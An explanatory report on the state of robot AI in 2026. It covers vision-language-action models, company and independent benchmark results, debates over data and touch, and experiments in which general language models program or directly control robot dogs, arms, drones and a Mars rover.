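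A simulation that matches real results well on one set-up may not do so on another. Hickok reports that SIMPLER, an earlier simulated test, ranked real policies well in its original study but agreed only weakly with new real attempts. A simulated score also becomes less informative when engineers use it as a target. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even small differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score. It tests policies in many randomly generated scenes to make overfitting harder.

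Engineers therefore still need real attempts to find out how often a robot fails, but for low-risk tasks this may not take long. The formula behind RAND's 275 million miles also applies to robot arms. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, engineers need about 300 attempts without a failure ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298$). Hickok's four policies typically took 38 to 59 seconds per attempt, so one arm could finish in three to five hours, plus the time to reset the table between attempts. The result would cover only the objects and rooms in the test, and a robot for people's homes would need to pass tests with a great many objects and rooms.

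## How far have models trained on robot data come?

Simulated practice still gives robots too little experience of real objects, so some companies train their models mainly on recordings of physical work. By 2026, robots running the best of these models could fold shirts, make espresso and put phones into cases, using simple grippers and a few cameras. But most of the impressive figures come from the companies, and older models have done much worse in independent tests.

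### From camera images to movements

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from internet data to answer questions about pictures. It can therefore recognise a mug before engineers train it on any robot data.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented movements as text. Its designers divided the range of each number in a command into 256 intervals and gave each interval a token. If a hand can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, each interval covers about 0.4 millimetres. The network learns to predict these tokens the same way it learns to predict words. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the correct token.

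This method needs few changes to the network, but it is slow because the network produces tokens one at a time. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per command, or 700 numbers for one second of movement at 50 commands a second. *$\pi_{0.7}$* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Physical Intelligence avoids this delay. A network with four billion parameters interprets the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" with 860 million parameters produces all the commands together.

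The action expert learns by flow matching, which the company also used for its first VLA, $\pi_0$. Flow matching trains a network to turn random numbers into a movement. Let $a$ be a recorded sequence of commands, $\epsilon$ an equally long list of random numbers, and $s$ a random number between 0 and 1. The training program mixes the recording with the noise:

$$a_s = s\,a + (1-s)\,\epsilon$$

The network receives this mixture along with $s$, the robot's observations $o$ and the instruction $c$. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, and its loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

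$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(a_s, s, o, c) - (a - \epsilon)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Suppose the recorded command is a single number, 10, meaning 10 centimetres to the right. The noise is −2 and $s$ is 0.25. The mixture is $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times (-2) = 1$, and the correct direction is $10 - (-2) = 12$. Following it for the remaining three quarters of the way gives $1 + 0.75 \times 12 = 10$, the recorded command. To control a robot, the network starts from pure noise and takes five steps, predicting the direction again at each one.

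Predicting the command directly would be simpler, but it fails when a task has several good solutions. If half the demonstrators reached around the left of a vase and half around the right, a network that minimises its squared error will learn the average path, which goes into the vase. With flow matching, the random starting numbers determine which side the robot reaches around.

The $\pi_{0.7}$ model issues commands in chunks of 50. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a newer chunk, so on most of the company's robots the model uses new images every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, while the robot keeps moving.

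A policy that only imitates demonstrations tends to work at the demonstrator's pace, and like the imitation-trained cars, it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence therefore trained $\pi^*_{0.6}$ with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, producing a separate specialist version for each task. It then added recordings of those attempts, including failures, to the training data for $\pi_{0.7}$. It labeled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a time that only the fastest 15% of recordings achieved.

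Ai and colleagues found that this single model performed about as well as the specialists, and completed more tasks per hour at box building and the harder laundry task. It did significantly worse without the labels or without the recorded attempts. So a general model can learn from earlier models' attempts, including bad ones, if the labels distinguish them from good ones.

### What the companies report

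Physical Intelligence's main rival in published results is Generalist, which released GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August. All the figures below are the companies' own, from Ai and colleagues and from Generalist's *GEN-1* and *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*.

| Model | Task | Attempts reported | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.7}$ | Tasks in its training data | Not given | Often over 90% |
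| $\pi_{0.7}$ | New tasks, or familiar tasks on a different robot | Not given | 60–80% |
| $\pi_{0.7}$ | Folding a shirt on a robot with no folding data | Not given | 80% |
| GEN-1 | Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | Over 200 in a row | 99% |
| GEN-1 | Folding boxes | 200 in a row | 99% |
| GEN-1 | Packing phones | 100 in a row | 99% |
| GEN-1 | Packing blocks | 1,800 in a row | Not given |
| GEN-1 | Folding T-shirts | 86 in a row | Not given |
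| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks, after one demonstration | Not given | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | The same ten tasks, after brief training | Not given | 83% |

An unbroken run is weaker evidence than a success rate over a fixed number of attempts, because the company can choose which run to show. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 13% chance of completing 200 attempts in a row, so it would probably produce such a run within a few tries. It would almost never complete 1,800. If every block ended up where it should, GEN-1 must be far more than 99% reliable at that task. But Generalist describes these as runs without human intervention, so they could include some poor results that nobody corrected.

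The company also acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried. On the three tasks with published success rates, a network without pretraining averaged 19%, and the previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%. Pretraining explains most of the rise from 19% to 64%. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to attribute because GEN-1 had more data and computing power, as well as reinforcement learning and other changes.

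GEN-1.5 scored lower on a harder test. Engineers put a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then tries the task, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, with no further training. Ten training steps on five minutes of data raised the average success rate to 83%, whereas earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps. Engineers could also prompt the real robot with a demonstration recorded in a simulator, even though the model's training data contained no simulations.

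The shirt-folding test is the most informative of the $\pi_{0.7}$ results, because people also took it. Ten expert teleoperators each made three attempts, without practice, to fold a shirt with the same pair of industrial arms as the model, which they had never used for this task. Ai and colleagues report that the operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so there is a small error somewhere. With only 30 attempts, chance could easily move the operators' rate by 14 percentage points, so they may really be better or worse than the model. They would presumably also have improved with practice.

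The best test of the connection claim would compare a model with a person operating the same unfamiliar robot, and this comes close. But $\pi_{0.7}$ is a specialised robot model rather than a general-purpose one, and it had trained on other tasks with these arms. It did adapt its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better than the tilted grip the demonstrators had used on the smaller robot.

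People can also teach $\pi_{0.7}$ a longer task by talking it through each step. In one test, a person told the robot to open an air fryer, pick up a sweet potato, put it in and close the fryer. The researchers then trained a second network on instructions like these, and it directed the robot about as well as the person had. The researchers had collected no robot data for this task, but they acknowledge that a data set this large may contain similar actions under other names.

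### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests have produced much lower scores for models that developers can download. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) covers four tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The $\pi_0$ model succeeded about 72% of the time, and its success rate fell by roughly 13% when the objects were new to it. Two other vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, succeeded only about 13% of the time in the familiar setting.

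Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. ACT, a smaller policy that isn't built on a language model, reached 48% on those four tasks. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested it on ten other tasks, where it succeeded in 18% of 50 attempts, and in 8% when the conditions changed.

Developers can also test policies on physical robots under standard conditions, using a public platform described in *RoboChallenge* (2025). *StarVLA-α* (2026) gives results for 11 of the platform's tasks with one type of arm. The paper's new model completed 33.6% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$. Their progress scores were 54.5 and 27.6, so both models often got partway through a task and then failed.

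These results are for models other than $\pi_{0.7}$, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5, so they don't contradict the companies' figures, but they show how much a success rate depends on the tasks and the amount of extra training. GEN-1 had about an hour of robot data for each task in its results, while $\pi_{0.7}$ had no extra training for any single task. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a newer benchmark with four types of robot at several sites, gives models separate scores with and without extra training for each task, which should make fair comparisons easier.

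### How useful is 99%?

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a job of 50 independent steps in about 61% of attempts ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). To complete the job 99% of the time, it could fail at no more than about one step in 5,000.

Noticing and correcting half of its mistakes would raise the robot's completion rate to 78% ($0.995^{50}$), and correcting nine in ten would raise it to 95% ($0.999^{50}$). In an example from Generalist, someone bumps a washer out of position in the gripper. GEN-1 may put the washer down and pick it up again, or adjust it with the other hand. Teaching robots to recover like this could improve their performance on long jobs sooner than making every first attempt nearly perfect.

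GEN-1's 99% success rate is for folding a whole box, so it already includes errors at every step. The robot takes about 12 seconds per box, so working continuously it would fold about 300 an hour and spoil three. A warehouse might accept that failure rate for boxes, but a hospital would not accept it for handling syringes.

Some commercial robots already make errors about this often. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages in warehouses and postal facilities. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) reports that the machines drop a package a few times an hour and that people help when they do. In four years, the machines sorted over 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data. If that means 22 years of operation, each machine handled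 about 520 packages an hour, and three drops an hour would mean a success rate of 99.4%. The figures come from a co-founder, and the machines combine learned models with conventional engineering, but the example shows that a robot can be useful even if it regularly makes mistakes.

The evidence for general-purpose robots at work is much weaker. The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) includes a photograph of a Figure humanoid at a BMW plant in South Carolina, but the photograph doesn't show how much work the robot does. Generalist offered GEN-1 to early-access partners in April 2026, which shows commercial interest rather than reliable operation. Physical Intelligence itself tested $\pi_{0.7}$ in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the model's training data. None of this verifies that a general-purpose robot can do factory work or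 housework unaided for months. Most humanoids are still learning from teleoperators or in simulators, according to Scientific American.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of data. His argument runs as follows:

1. The text and images used to train a large vision-language model would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view.
2. A robot needs recordings that combine video with motor commands, and the largest such data set reported by 2025 covered about one year.
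3. It took many robots and operators a little under a year to collect.
4. At that rate, a data set for robots as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

He relies on standard conversions from data to time. One set of assumptions that gives about the same answer is 17 trillion tokens, three quarters of a word per token, and a person who reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

$$\frac{1.7 \times 10^{13} \times 0.75}{240 \times 525{,}600} \approx 101{,}000\ \text{years}$$

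The estimate is rough. In his interview with The Robot Report, Goldberg said the 100,000 years was the time it would take to read the text alone, without the images. But even if he were wrong by a factor of ten, the gap would still be very large.

But the calculation only works as a forecast if nobody collects data any faster. Goldberg is right that a teleoperator produces only eight hours of data in an eight-hour day, but many people can work at once. If 100,000 people each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would finish in about 4.4 years. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion. The project would be huge, but the obstacle would be money and organisation rather than a 100,000-year wait. Goldberg himself doesn't expect to wait 100,000 years, although he told The Robot Report that humanoid surgeons and butlers wouldn't arrive within ten years.

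Companies have also found cheaper ways to record people. Generalist pretrains on data from people who wear low-cost devices while they work, so it needs no robot time at that stage. The company reports over half a million hours of such data, or about 57 years. If all of this counts, Goldberg's gap shrinks from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. The recordings contain human movements rather than motor commands, which is a reason to doubt that they count. But the GEN-1 model needed only about an hour of robot data per task to learn both the task and the robot, which is good evidence that the recordings help.

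Existing video is another possible source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, but he says software can't recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional images. Ai and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They trained an image generator on web data, video of people at work and robot recordings to generate images of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. The VLA then generates the movements needed to produce that scene.

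These pictures improved shirt folding on the unfamiliar arms. They were also critical when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after being trained only on the opposite task. So video can teach a model what should happen even if it can't teach exact finger movements.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already doing paid work. Ambi's robots have collected 22 years of data this way, far more than the one-year data set in his estimate, but nearly all of it comes from handling packages. In a test with $\pi_{0.7}$, removing the most varied 20% of the model's robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. Another thousand hours of sorting packages may therefore help a model less than a few hours in kitchens it hasn't seen.

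More data can even make a model worse. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of a set of laundry recordings, or on all of them, with and without the quality labels. The versions with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, but those without labels could get worse. Hours of data are therefore a poor measure of how close robots are to general competence, and the true gap could be much smaller or larger than Goldberg's estimate.

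A better guide would be a measured trend in how much each extra hour of data improves a model. Generalist reports that GEN-1.5's error in predicting the next action kept falling through more than eight months of training, and says it sees no sign of a limit yet. It measured the error on recordings kept out of the training data. This is evidence against an early plateau, but a model can get better at predicting what people do without getting much better at completing a task.

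### Does dexterity require touch?

Brooks thinks that many robotics companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He notes that Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids on video of people at work, which shows movement but not force. He argues that speech recognition succeeded partly because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Image recognition and language models also rely on carefully prepared inputs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch.

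Human hands sense much that a camera misses. They have about 17,000 touch receptors in their hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a test in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several matches and took about four times as long.

The test is strong evidence that touch makes people quicker and more precise. But she eventually lit the match, so the test also shows that a person can do a delicate task without feeling in the fingertips, though she still had sensation in the rest of her hand, which most robots lack.

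Recent results count against a broad version of Brooks's argument. Ai and colleagues give $\pi_{0.7}$ camera images and joint positions but no touch readings, and it can still peel vegetables, fold laundry and make espresso. The company also tested it on tasks from its "Robot Olympics" experiments, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt the right way out. Brooks had cited a robot Olympics proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson as a list of things that an eight-year-old can do and humanoids can't.

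Holson had already explained why laundry is a fairly easy case. A robot can see whether it has hold of a towel, it doesn't need much force, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. Joint positions also give some indication of force, because an arm that stops short of its target may be pushing against something. This signal is crude compared with a fingertip's sense of touch, and it wouldn't be much use for handling a match.

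Someone recording a task with a handheld gripper can feel the object through it, so the recorded movements reflect touch even if the device doesn't measure it. Generalist thinks this is one reason its recordings are faster and more fluid than those made by teleoperation. Some researchers are trying to record touch as well. A group at MIT attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove-like device. The wearer's finger movements control the hand, and its sensors record contact.

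So robots can do many useful jobs without touch sensors, but Brooks may still be right that they can't match human hands without them. The $\pi_{0.7}$ robots all used two-fingered grippers, on tasks that suit such grippers. The best test would be to train the same policy with and without touch readings and compare the two at jobs such as striking a match or doing up a button. If both did equally well after enough training, that would be strong evidence against Brooks's argument.

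### Do hands or software limit robots now?

Comparisons with teleoperators help to separate hardware problems from software problems. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available models on a single industrial-style arm and timed people teleoperating the same arm. The best model took about seven times as long per operation as the people did, so the software caused most of the delay.

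In the shirt-folding test, however, $\pi_{0.7}$ did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts. Better software might not help much on that task unless it outperformed people, which it sometimes can. GEN-1 works faster than its demonstrators on some tasks, so a person's performance by remote control isn't the limit of what the machine can do.

Hardware is a more serious problem for work that requires fingers. Brooks says nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use, and that two parallel fingers have been the standard design since the 1960s. Better software can use such a gripper in new ways, but the gripper still lacks a third finger to steady a screw while the other two turn it.

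Computing hardware can also be a limit. The fastest version of $\pi_{0.7}$ needs one data-centre chip, and the image generator needs four more to produce its images in 1.25 seconds. A robot can use chips in another room, but a household would have to pay for them or rely on a fast connection.

The main limits therefore depend on the job. With simple grippers and sturdy objects, they seem to be the software's speed and reliability, which both improved quickly in 2026. Tasks that need fingers and touch are harder to judge, because a teleoperator can't feel what the robot is holding. If the teleoperator fails too, we can't tell whether the cause is the robot's hand or the lack of touch feedback.

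## What can a general-purpose language model do with a robot's ready-made software?

Many robots come with software that handles the details of movement. The owner of a robot dog can tell it to walk forward at one metre per second, and the manufacturer's software works out how to move the twelve joints in its legs. A language model that can write programs might therefore be able to control the dog without any training on robot data, by using this software as it would any other.

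### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, asked eight of its researchers and engineers to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. None had much experience with robots. Anthropic split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Each team first drove its dog with the manufacturer's controller. It then had to connect a laptop to the dog, get data from the dog's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write a program for driving the dog, and finally make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

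The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the dog and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and wrong advice online led the team without Claude to reject the easiest one. That team still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Once connected, they wrote their driving program faster than the team with Claude did. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself.

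The model in that experiment, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone because it also got stuck connecting to the dog. In a June 2026 follow-up, also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported that a newer model, Opus 4.7, could do most of them. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and its moves to the next task. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the team with Claude.

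But the model couldn't get the robot dog to bring back the ball. Its program lined the dog up behind the ball, then made it push too clumsily. People using controllers had brought the ball back after some practice, by watching where it rolled and adjusting their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the dog was capable of the task and the problem was how the model's program controlled it.

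Ilie and colleagues ran only three trials, though an 18-fold difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Anthropic was testing its own model, each human time comes from a single team, and the teams spent much of the day working out how to connect to a robot that people had already written plenty about online. The manufacturer's software did the walking, so none of the tasks involved low-level control.

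### The same models with different controls

Anthropic tested low-level control separately in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). The study gave twelve models from five companies control of several simulated robots, including the same type of robot dog, a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom, and a fixed-base arm with seven joints. It also included simple exercises, such as balancing a pendulum, and a few informal trials on a physical robot dog.

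The models controlled the robot through different interfaces. With direct control, the model chose each command itself. It could also write a program to control the robot, train a new policy by reinforcement learning, or send commands to a policy that somebody else had already trained.

| Robot | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Chose each motor command | Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
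| Dog | Wrote a control program | The best programs balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Dog | Gave speeds and turns to a trained walking policy | Up to 54 points out of 100 on navigation tasks |
| Humanoid | Chose commands, wrote a program or trained a policy | No model made it stand up |
| Arm | Chose each movement of the hand | 0 to 5.5% success on kitchen tasks |
| Arm | Reviewed the movements of a trained policy | Much better than direct control, but worse than the policy alone |

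The kitchen tasks included putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received images of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and chose the hand's next movement. Each model made 200 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes (5.5%), and many models had none. Newer models generally got further before they failed. For example, Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object and grasp it.

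Newer models also improved more from one attempt to the next. On the pendulum, most models did about equally badly on the first attempt, and the better ones did better later by changing their approach after a failure. This ability is useful when a few failures are acceptable, but in the balance tests the researchers could reset the simulator after each fall.

### Eighty-three commands a second

Current language models are too slow to control a legged robot directly in real time. Berman and colleagues estimate that this takes about 83 commands a second. Without extra reasoning, current models produce one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would have to be 200 to 400 times faster.

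A simple model of falling shows why this matters. Treat a humanoid as a weight on top of a stiff, light rod of height $h$, leaning from the vertical by a small angle $\theta_0$. If nothing corrects the lean, it grows roughly as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With $h = 0.7$ metres, a lean of 1 degree becomes 30 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. A controller that issues 83 commands a second has about 90 chances to correct the lean in that time. A language model would still be working on its first command when the robot hit the floor.

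Berman's team therefore paused the simulator while a model computed its next command for the legs, so the results for the dog and the humanoid are a best case that no model could have achieved in real time. Since the humanoid never stood up even with these pauses, faster chips alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The team did not pause the simulator for the arm, but an arm fixed to a base doesn't fall over while it waits, so slowness is a poor explanation for the 5.5%. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference to most results and sometimes made them worse.

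A model can get around the speed problem by writing a program once, which a computer then runs as fast as the legs require. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote programs that balanced the dog about as well as those written by the best Claude models, though they were far behind those models when they had to choose the motor commands themselves. Drones already divide the work in a similar way. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), a paper about using AI to write a drone's command software, leaves keeping the drone level to existing firmware, which it compares to breathing and reflexes in a person.

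### Planning a drive on Mars

Slowness hardly matters for a rover on Mars, because a radio signal takes about twenty minutes to get there and nobody can steer the rover in real time. Human planners choose a series of waypoints, send them, and find out later how the drive went. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates NASA's Perseverance rover, reports in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned with Claude.

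The planning went roughly as follows:

1. JPL's engineers gave Claude images from orbit, data on the slope of the ground, and information from their years of driving the rover.
2. Claude identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a route.
3. It reviewed the route, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.
4. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, and sent them to Mars.

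The rover's drivers made minor changes to Claude's route, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. JPL's article therefore slightly overstates Claude's role when it describes the route as the work of an AI "without the input of human route planners". At one narrow corridor, for example, the drivers had pictures from the ground that Claude hadn't received. These showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

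The rover also has its own navigation software, which steers it around obstacles between waypoints. Claude did a job that normally takes skilled people a long time, but the job was interpreting maps and writing code. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the planning time. Two short drives are too few to confirm this or to show how often such a route would strand the rover. Checking each plan before the rover moves greatly reduces that risk, but this is possible only because the terrain barely changes from one day to the next.

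### Overruling a policy that works

A language model that directs a robot's existing software also has to leave it alone at the right times. In the kitchen tests, Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model trained to move the arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

This hybrid control raised every model's success rate far above its rate with direct control. But MolmoAct did even better without a language model supervising it, so most of the improvement came from MolmoAct's skill. Mythos Preview, which was the best at controlling the arm directly, was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 or 4.6 because it replaced too many movements that would have worked.

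It is hard to improve on a policy that usually succeeds. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on its own. Suppose the supervisor ruins a share $a$ of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescues a share $b$ of those that would have failed. The combined success rate is

$$p(1-a) + (1-p)b,$$

which is higher than $p$ only if $(1-p)b > pa$. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time and the supervisor ruins one in ten of its good attempts, the supervisor has to rescue nine in ten of the bad ones just to break even.

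A language model can't lower the success rate of a policy that always fails. The researchers tested this case with three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 sometimes succeeded, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of its attempts. Each model made only 36 attempts, so their exact ranking is uncertain. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's movements about as often on these tasks as on the familiar ones, which suggests that they weren't judging whether the movements were any good.

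A good supervisor would therefore need to predict fairly accurately when the policy will fail. Otherwise, a simple rule, such as intervening only after a failed attempt, might work better than reviewing every movement.

### Losing track of the robot

Models have trouble working out where a robot is, even when its ready-made software moves it well. Berman's team tested this with the simulated dog and its trained walking policy, using eleven tasks that included getting through a maze and returning to the start from memory. Adding a compass that gave the model the dog's heading in degrees improved scores for every model and setting they tried. Drawing a crosshair on the camera image or colouring it by distance mostly didn't help.

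There was a similar problem with the arm. The researchers gave the models a cursor that they could move over the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. On a set of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). The arm and its commands hadn't changed, so much of the difficulty must have been in judging positions from pictures. The simulator presumably gave exact distances, though, and a real depth sensor would be less accurate.

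The informal trials with a real robot dog went wrong in similar ways. The researchers asked models to walk it once around the corridors of an office using only its camera. None succeeded, whatever software the researchers put around the model. Some models missed a turning. Others tried to turn before reaching the corridor, or turned too far and went back the way they had come. In one run, Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to the left of the crosshair, but it was directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

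The evaluation company Andon Labs had found related failures a year earlier with a wheeled robot. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) asked six models to help deliver butter around an office. The robot came with software for mapping, avoiding obstacles and driving to a point on the map. It had no arms, so people put the butter on its tray. Three people operated the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

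People completed 95% of the tasks on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. Each model attempted each of the six tasks only five times, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is large.

Some of the gap had nothing to do with controlling a robot. In one task, the customer had left their desk, and no model noticed and asked where they were. In another, the robot had to wait until the customer took the butter, but Grok 4 sent it back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery. Without these two tasks, Gemini's average would be 55% and the human average 100%.

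Much of the remaining difficulty was in navigation. When the robot could travel only four metres per command, models tended to choose points in a straight line towards the kitchen, even when a wall was in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed commands had let the robot drift around the corner. Precise movement was sometimes a problem too. During testing, a model drove the robot towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge.

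These were 2025 models, and their successors would probably score higher. But newer models failed the office loop in 2026, so keeping track of the robot was still a problem. Training on robot data didn't obviously help either. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini adapted for reasoning about robots, scored 27%, below the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How far do ready-made commands carry over to other machines?

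The models did best when engineers had already turned movement into software commands and there was time to check a plan, and worst when they had to make the fine corrections themselves. Comparing a Mars route with a plate on a stove is not entirely fair, because the tasks differ as well as the controls. The kitchen tests are better evidence because the tasks and the arm stayed the same, and success still depended heavily on what controlled the movements.

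Once suitable commands exist, the same system can operate very different machines. In *RACAS*, Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues (2026) used one language-model system to control a wheeled robot, an underwater vehicle and a jointed robotic limb whose design was too new for the model to have learned about. For each machine, they wrote a description, a list of commands such as "move forwards", and the task, without retraining the model or changing the system's code.

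The system found its target on every machine, but it used more commands than necessary. The limb needed about 10 on average, compared with 22 when commands were chosen at random. The minimum was 3. The real wheeled robot needed 26 commands when 7 would have been enough. Each command took 5 to 10 seconds. The tasks involved only finding and approaching objects, and Ashley's team didn't test handling them, partly because it would have been too slow.

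A drone needs faster corrections than this, so in *Project Pilot* the models wrote the flight software in advance. Andon Labs asked 15 models to write programs that would let a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. It split the work into five parts and compared each with software that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. According to Anthropic and Andon Labs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's software on four of the five parts in its best runs, but on only three on average. On a real drone, its program followed a person more closely than the staff's did. But the model had built an inaccurate map of the office, and the drone flew at a wall that the program had identified as a doorway.

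These results suggest that how hard it is to connect a model to a robot depends on the control interface. By mid-2026, models could connect to a documented robot and program it faster than people who weren't roboticists, so that step is no longer a serious obstacle. But they couldn't reliably keep track of where the robot was, and they rarely moved a hand precisely enough to finish a job. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and adding a compass or a cursor helped enough that some of the remaining problems may be fairly easy to fix. No such aid got the humanoid off the floor, and for now a robot like that needs a trained policy to keep it upright.

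## Can a language model control a robot's movements directly?

In tests from July 2026, language models completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks when they chose each movement of a robot arm. That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable general-purpose model, and several groups connected it to robot arms with no trained robot policy in between. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the earlier models, but only on some kinds of task.

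### From camera image to movement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Suppose the task is to pick up a pair of scissors. The control loop works like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, three camera images (one from the robot's head and one from each wrist), the position of each gripper and the angles of the joints.
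2. The model replies with one command, which can set a hand target and a gripper opening for each arm, 14 numbers in all. The model might move the right gripper to a point above the scissors' hinge and leave everything else where it is.
3. Conventional software checks the target. If the arm can't reach it, the robot stays still and the model gets an error message. Otherwise, a geometric solver works out a path for the joints.
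4. The robot follows the path, at 25 commands a second.
5. The harness sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target. The model then chooses its next command.

The model can go round this loop up to 100 times, or give up. The simulator alone decides whether it has succeeded.

The model has to judge distances from ordinary colour images, because the researchers gave it no depth sensor.

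Step 5 lets the model correct its mistakes. To test whether it did, the researchers interfered with eight pick-up tasks that Astra could already do. When they shifted every movement in a random direction, by 10 centimetres on average, Astra still completed three. In one run it noted that it had missed its target by 129 millimetres. It completed all eight tasks with the camera images upside down, and four with the coordinate axes reversed. The researchers did not tell Astra about the reversal, but the limits listed in its instructions changed sign, which was a clue. Eight hand-picked tasks are too few to measure how well Astra corrects its mistakes, but it was reacting to what it saw at least some of the time.

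### Good at meaning, bad at precision

Astra completed 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, 50 for each task. DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard, had completed 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, completed 0.88% with the same harness, and DeepSeek-Flash completed 1.92% of a smaller sample.

RoboDojo averages five groups of tasks, and Astra's results varied widely between them:

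| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best policy in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

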